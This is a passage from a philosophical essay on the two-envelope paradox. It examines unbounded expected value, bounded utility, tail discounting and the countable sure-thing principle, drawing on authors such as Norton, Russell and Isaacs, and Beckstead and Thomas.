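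Whether this last loss shrinks or grows as the list gets longer depends on r. If the final pair is 10^N and 10^(N+1) dollars, the loss at the top contributes 4.5 × (1 − r) × (10r)^N dollars before rescaling. For r = 1/20, this contribution halves with each new pair and tends to zero, so leaving it out of the endless game makes no difference. For r = 1/2, it grows fivefold with each new pair. The endless game has no top prize, so this loss never occurs, but the gains it cancelled in the finite game remain.

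Norton traces the conflicting answers to the order in which one adds the terms. In the r = 1/2 game, the gains and losses from swapping without looking, each multiplied by its probability, are

2.25 − 2.25 + 11.25 − 11.25 + 56.25 − 56.25 + …

The first two terms come from the pair $1 and $10, the next two from $10 and $100, and so on. Adding them pair by pair gives zero, which matches the symmetry of the game. A player who reasons from the amount in his own envelope groups the loss from each pair with the gain from the next, and gets 2.25 + 9 + 45 + …, which grows without limit. Reasoning from the amount in the other envelope gives the same numbers with minus signs. Norton holds that none of these is the true total, because the series doesn't settle on any value. On his view, the expected gain from swapping without looking is undefined, not zero. This leaves open whether it would be rational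 to swap anyway.

This can happen even when the total gain is finite. Clark and Shackel give an example, which they credit to Robert Black, where the amounts are powers of two and the probabilities fall just fast enough to keep the total gain finite. The expected gain from swapping is positive at every amount, but these gains, weighted by their probabilities, add up to only 7/12 of a pound. Grouping the same terms by the amount in the other envelope gives a loss of 7/12 of a pound, and grouping them by pair of amounts gives zero. The expected value of each envelope is still infinite, as Bowler's argument requires.

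## What the puzzle shows about unbounded expected value

The unlimited game with r = 1/2 has a proper distribution, and the sums that favour swapping are correct, so the paradox has to come from something else. It is easiest to understand as a conflict between three claims.

1. Whatever amount a player finds, swapping is better.
2. What is better given every possible observation is better before observing (the countable sure-thing principle).
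3. Before anyone looks, the two envelopes offer the same chances of the same prizes, so neither is better.

The first two claims imply that swapping is better even before the player looks, and the third implies that it isn't. At least one of the three claims is false, but rejecting any of them has awkward consequences.

### A ceiling on value

The case for swapping at every amount assumes that a player values each extra dollar as much as the last. Suppose that money above $1 million is no use to him. If he finds $1 million, the other envelope contains $100,000 with probability 2/3 or $10 million with probability 1/3, and he values the $10 million at only $1 million. The other envelope is worth $400,000 to him on average, so he keeps the $1 million.

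With $100,000 he would still swap, because the other envelope is worth $340,000 to him on average. With $10 million or more he doesn't care, because the other envelope is sure to contain at least $1 million. So he refuses to swap only when he finds $1 million. That happens in 3 games out of 256, and swapping then would lose him $600,000 on average, just enough to cancel his gains from swapping at all the smaller amounts.

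This is a crude form of bounded utility. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2009) note in *Preference for equivalent random variables* that Savage's theory of rational choice requires utility to be bounded once options can have infinitely many outcomes. Gill thinks that bounding utility also evades the puzzle. For money, though, it seems the right answer, since a player would run out of things to buy long before reaching 10^20 dollars.

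But the envelopes could instead contain years of happy life or lives saved, and it is much harder to believe that the ten-billionth life saved matters less than the first. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then with one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks good because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years and less than one chance in 10^21 that it works.

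Anyone who prefers the original year to that last ticket must either turn down some trade along the way or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory *timid* if, according to it, a tiny drop in probability sometimes outweighs any increase in the prize, however large. They call it *reckless* if, according to it, a tiny chance of a large enough prize is always better than a sure thing. A theory that ranks options by expected value is timid if it sets an upper limit on value, and reckless otherwise.

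A ceiling produces some odd preferences. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life comes very close to it. One gamble offers those years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Another offers 10^80 years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone with this ceiling can prefer the first gamble, because one second of misery matters more to him than the extra years.

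The ceiling can also make a choice depend on things nobody can affect. If enough good lives have already been lived in distant galaxies, the world is close to the ceiling, and greatly improving hundreds of millions of lives on Earth hardly makes it better.

A ceiling on value doesn't stop expected value from favoring long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia with good records of a happy past, though its historians can't quite rule out forgery. One policy would help everyone now alive, but only if the records are genuine. Another would help only a few people, and only if the records are forged. If the records are genuine, however, the world is already near the ceiling and helping everyone adds almost nothing, so the second policy can have the higher expected value.

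### Ignoring small probabilities

A player could instead value every dollar equally but ignore very small probabilities. The pair 10^n and 10^(n+1) dollars has probability 1/2^(n+1), which first falls below one in a million at n = 19. If he ignores that pair and all later ones, nineteen pairs remain, and the top prize is 10^19 dollars. A player who finds that amount assumes he has the larger prize and keeps it, which removes the paradox.

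This works only if he keeps ignoring the outcomes he decided to ignore before opening the envelope. Whenever he finds more than $1, the chance that the other envelope contains a larger prize is one in three. Suppose he finds 10^19 dollars. If he goes by his new probabilities, a prize of 10^20 dollars is too likely to ignore, so he swaps. He then wants to swap at every amount but sees no reason to do so beforehand, so he has given up the countable sure-thing principle instead. If he sticks to his original decision, he has to dismiss a one-in-three chance of 10^20 dollars, and if he finds 10^20 dollars in his own envelope, he is holding an amount he had ruled out.

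The results also depend on how finely he divides the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a 50% chance of ten years of happy life can be split into chances of a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. If he ignored them all, he would treat the offer as worthless.

They suggest a better version, called *tail discounting*, which ignores a gamble's very best and worst payoffs except to break ties. The ranking of gambles still changes abruptly at the threshold, so a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one. Tail discounting also still favors some long shots. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no ceiling, then for any sure thing, a 0.000011 probability of a large enough prize is better.

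### Better at every amount but not overall

Norton accepts that swapping is better whatever amount your envelope holds, and that the two envelopes are equally good while sealed. He argues that a gain at every amount doesn't imply an overall gain, because the gains from swapping have no meaningful sum.

The same thing happens when a player repeats the game. His average gain from swapping settles down if he counts only the games in which he finds a given amount. His average over all games never settles, because sooner or later he meets a gain or loss large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. Norton proves that in his powers-of-two game, the long-run average is more likely than not to lie outside any fixed range around zero, however wide.

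The player can still make some use of the figures. If he swaps whenever he finds $1,000 or less and otherwise keeps his envelope, he gains $281.25 a game on average. Raising the limit to $10,000 increases his average gain to $1,406.25, and every further rise increases it more. But if he drops the limit and always swaps, he has the same chances of the same prizes as if he never swapped. Norton explains that the strategies with a limit work because they treat the two envelopes differently.

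Rawling reaches much the same conclusion in *Perspectives on a Pair of Envelopes*. Speaks (2002) puts the point in terms of knowledge in *The two-envelope paradox and inference from an unknown*. A person may know that, whatever the amount is, swapping would be rational if he knew it, yet swapping now may not be rational.

This position is consistent but, as in the card version, it can cost the player money. Suppose the organiser charges $8 for a swap. Before the fee, a player who finds $1 is certain to gain $9 by swapping, and one who finds any larger amount expects to gain at least $24, so he pays for the swap whatever amount he finds. He thought the envelopes equally good before looking, yet he always ends up with the other one minus $8. A player who foresaw this would rather pay $5 to keep his envelope sealed.

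Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, tell a similar story, partly based on Chalmers's *The St. Petersburg Two-Envelope Paradox* (2002). Lin, who values every dollar equally, has a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, which pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its expected value is infinite. A stranger offers her $100 plus a ticket for a separate gamble of the same kind in exchange for her ticket, so she spends $50 on the round trip to his house. On his doorstep she learns that his ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, still unplayed, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have refused to trade whatever his ticket had won, and would have been $50 better off staying at home.

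Most decision theorists accept Savage's sure-thing principle for finite lists. Russell and Isaacs argue that nearly the same reasons support it for infinite ones. People who violate the finite principle can end up choosing options that are sure to turn out worse, paying to avoid information, and refusing the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their aims. Lin can end up doing all three. Some philosophers reply that a person's choices at different times are like the moves of different players, so sensible choices can add up to a bad result without anyone being irrational. But this reply would equally excuse violations of the finite principle.

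Norton's position does give one reason to treat the two principles differently. With a finite list of finite gambles, the overall expected value is the weighted average of the conditional ones, so the principle follows from the arithmetic. In the r = 1/2 game, there is no such average for the expected gain from swapping. Although the player still loses his $8, this explains how the principle can fail.

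If the countable principle stands, it can't be rational to swap at every amount. Russell and Isaacs show that the principle rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some fixed starting point. For someone who values every dollar equally, $1, $10, $100 and so on form such a series. The principle does not require an ordinary ceiling on value, because a person could satisfy it and still think a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any chance of the aquarium, however small, beats the park for certain. But she can't have an endless series of prospects in which each is infinitely better than the one before.

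Giving up expected value would not avoid the problem either. Beckstead and Thomas start from any prize and use recklessness to find a second prize so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain. They then find a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances is better than every prize it could yield. Someone holding it would refuse to exchange it for any of its prizes, but would be disappointed with whichever prize they won.

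Russell and Isaacs have doubts about their own conclusion. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee, who objects that if utility is bounded, there must be some date so distant that a person should give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. "To be honest, we're not sure what to think," they write. Their doubt seems fair for years of life, but for dollars, a ceiling on utility is much easier to accept than paying $8 for nothing.

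### Equal chances and equal value

Denying that the sealed envelopes are equally good would not remove the conflict. For every amount the player's own envelope might contain, the other has a higher conditional expected value, and vice versa. Under the countable sure-thing principle, he would therefore have to prefer each envelope to the other, which is incoherent whether or not equal chances make two gambles equally good. Russell and Isaacs make the same point about Lin's ticket and the stranger's.

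In other cases, unbounded utility does cause problems for the principle that gambles with the same chances of the same payoffs are equally good. Seidenfeld and colleagues make two modest assumptions: a gamble that always pays a fixed amount more than another is better, and trading one gamble for an equally good one is worth nothing. They show that someone who accepts both can't apply the principle to all gambles if these include ones like St Petersburg.

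An example with three tickets shows the problem. Let W be a St Petersburg ticket, and toss a separate fair coin. Ticket X pays $2 on heads and twice W's prize on tails, while ticket Y pays twice W's prize on heads and $2 on tails. X and Y each pay $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4 and so on, just as W does. If tickets with equal chances are equally good, trading W for X and trading Y for W are both worth nothing. But X and Y together always pay $2 more than twice W's prize, so trading W for X always turns out $2 better than trading Y for W. For instance, if W pays $8, the two trades lose $6 and $8 respectively on heads, and gain $8 and $6 on tails.

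Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that in such cases preference can't depend on utility and probability alone. But their conclusion gives a player no reason to prefer one sealed envelope to the other. X and W have the same probability distribution, but X pays exactly twice as much as W half the time, while W pays exactly twice as much as X only one time in eight. The two envelopes don't differ in this way, because exchanging them changes none of the probabilities.

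Clark and Shackel think that a player can compare the envelopes even though both have infinite expected values. They think the only correct way to add up the gains and losses is to pair each gain with its mirror-image loss, which gives a total of zero. To show that infinite expected values alone don't determine whether to swap, they describe a variant in which the organiser fills the player's envelope first and then puts half or double that amount in the other. They hold that the player should swap in this variant, even though the expected values are still infinite.

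But their variant has exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary game. In the r = 1/2 game, for example, suppose the organiser puts $1 in the player's envelope with probability 1/4, $10 with probability 3/8, $100 with probability 3/16 and so on. If the player has $1, the organiser puts $10 in the other envelope. Otherwise he puts in a tenth of the player's amount with probability 2/3 or ten times as much with probability 1/3. The player then has $1 and the other envelope $10 in 1/4 of games, and the reverse happens in 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 of games. The two arrangements of each larger pair are also equally likely, just as they are when the organiser shuffles the envelopes. The order of filling therefore seems irrelevant to the player, since it doesn't change his chances.

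Clark and Shackel also hold that a player who opens his envelope should ignore what he finds. They compare him to someone who tries to predict criminal verdicts after hearing only the defence. Meacham and Weisberg (2003), in *Clark and Shackel on the Two-Envelope Paradox*, object that this contradicts accepted decision theory and that Clark and Shackel are therefore proposing to revise it.

The objection seems right, because a player who finds $100 faces an ordinary bet with known odds and stakes. Clark and Shackel reply to such objections by imagining two players who each pay a quarter of their expected gain every time they swap. The two can't both profit, and the longer they play, the more likely both are to lose. This is a good argument against paying to swap at every amount, but it doesn't show that the bet at $100 is bad.

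### Very long finite games

Gill argues that expected value can mislead even when everything is finite. Suppose the organiser of the r = 1/2 game stops after forty pairs. The top prize is 10^40 dollars, which a player finds about once in 2.2 trillion games, and the expected value of an envelope is about 6 × 10^27 dollars. But in a million games the largest prize is usually around 10^20 or 10^21 dollars, so the average is around 10^14 or 10^15 dollars, trillions of times less than the expected value.

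Gill writes that in such a case expected value is "no guide to decision". He thinks philosophers who use the envelopes to test theories of unbounded utility are misguided. *Opening Two Envelopes* (2010) also reproduces the counterintuitive arguments in finite versions of the problem, and concludes that the arguments don't inherently require reasoning about infinite values.

Gill is right that cutting the list short doesn't make the expected value of the whole game useful. Over a million games, a player who always swaps is as likely to lose as to gain, even though swapping has a positive expected gain at practically every amount he will ever see. Gill's objection has less force against the separate bets. If a player swaps only when he finds $100, his average gain per swap will come close to $240 within a few thousand swaps.

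Nor does the forty-pair game produce the contradiction itself, because a player with the top prize would keep it.
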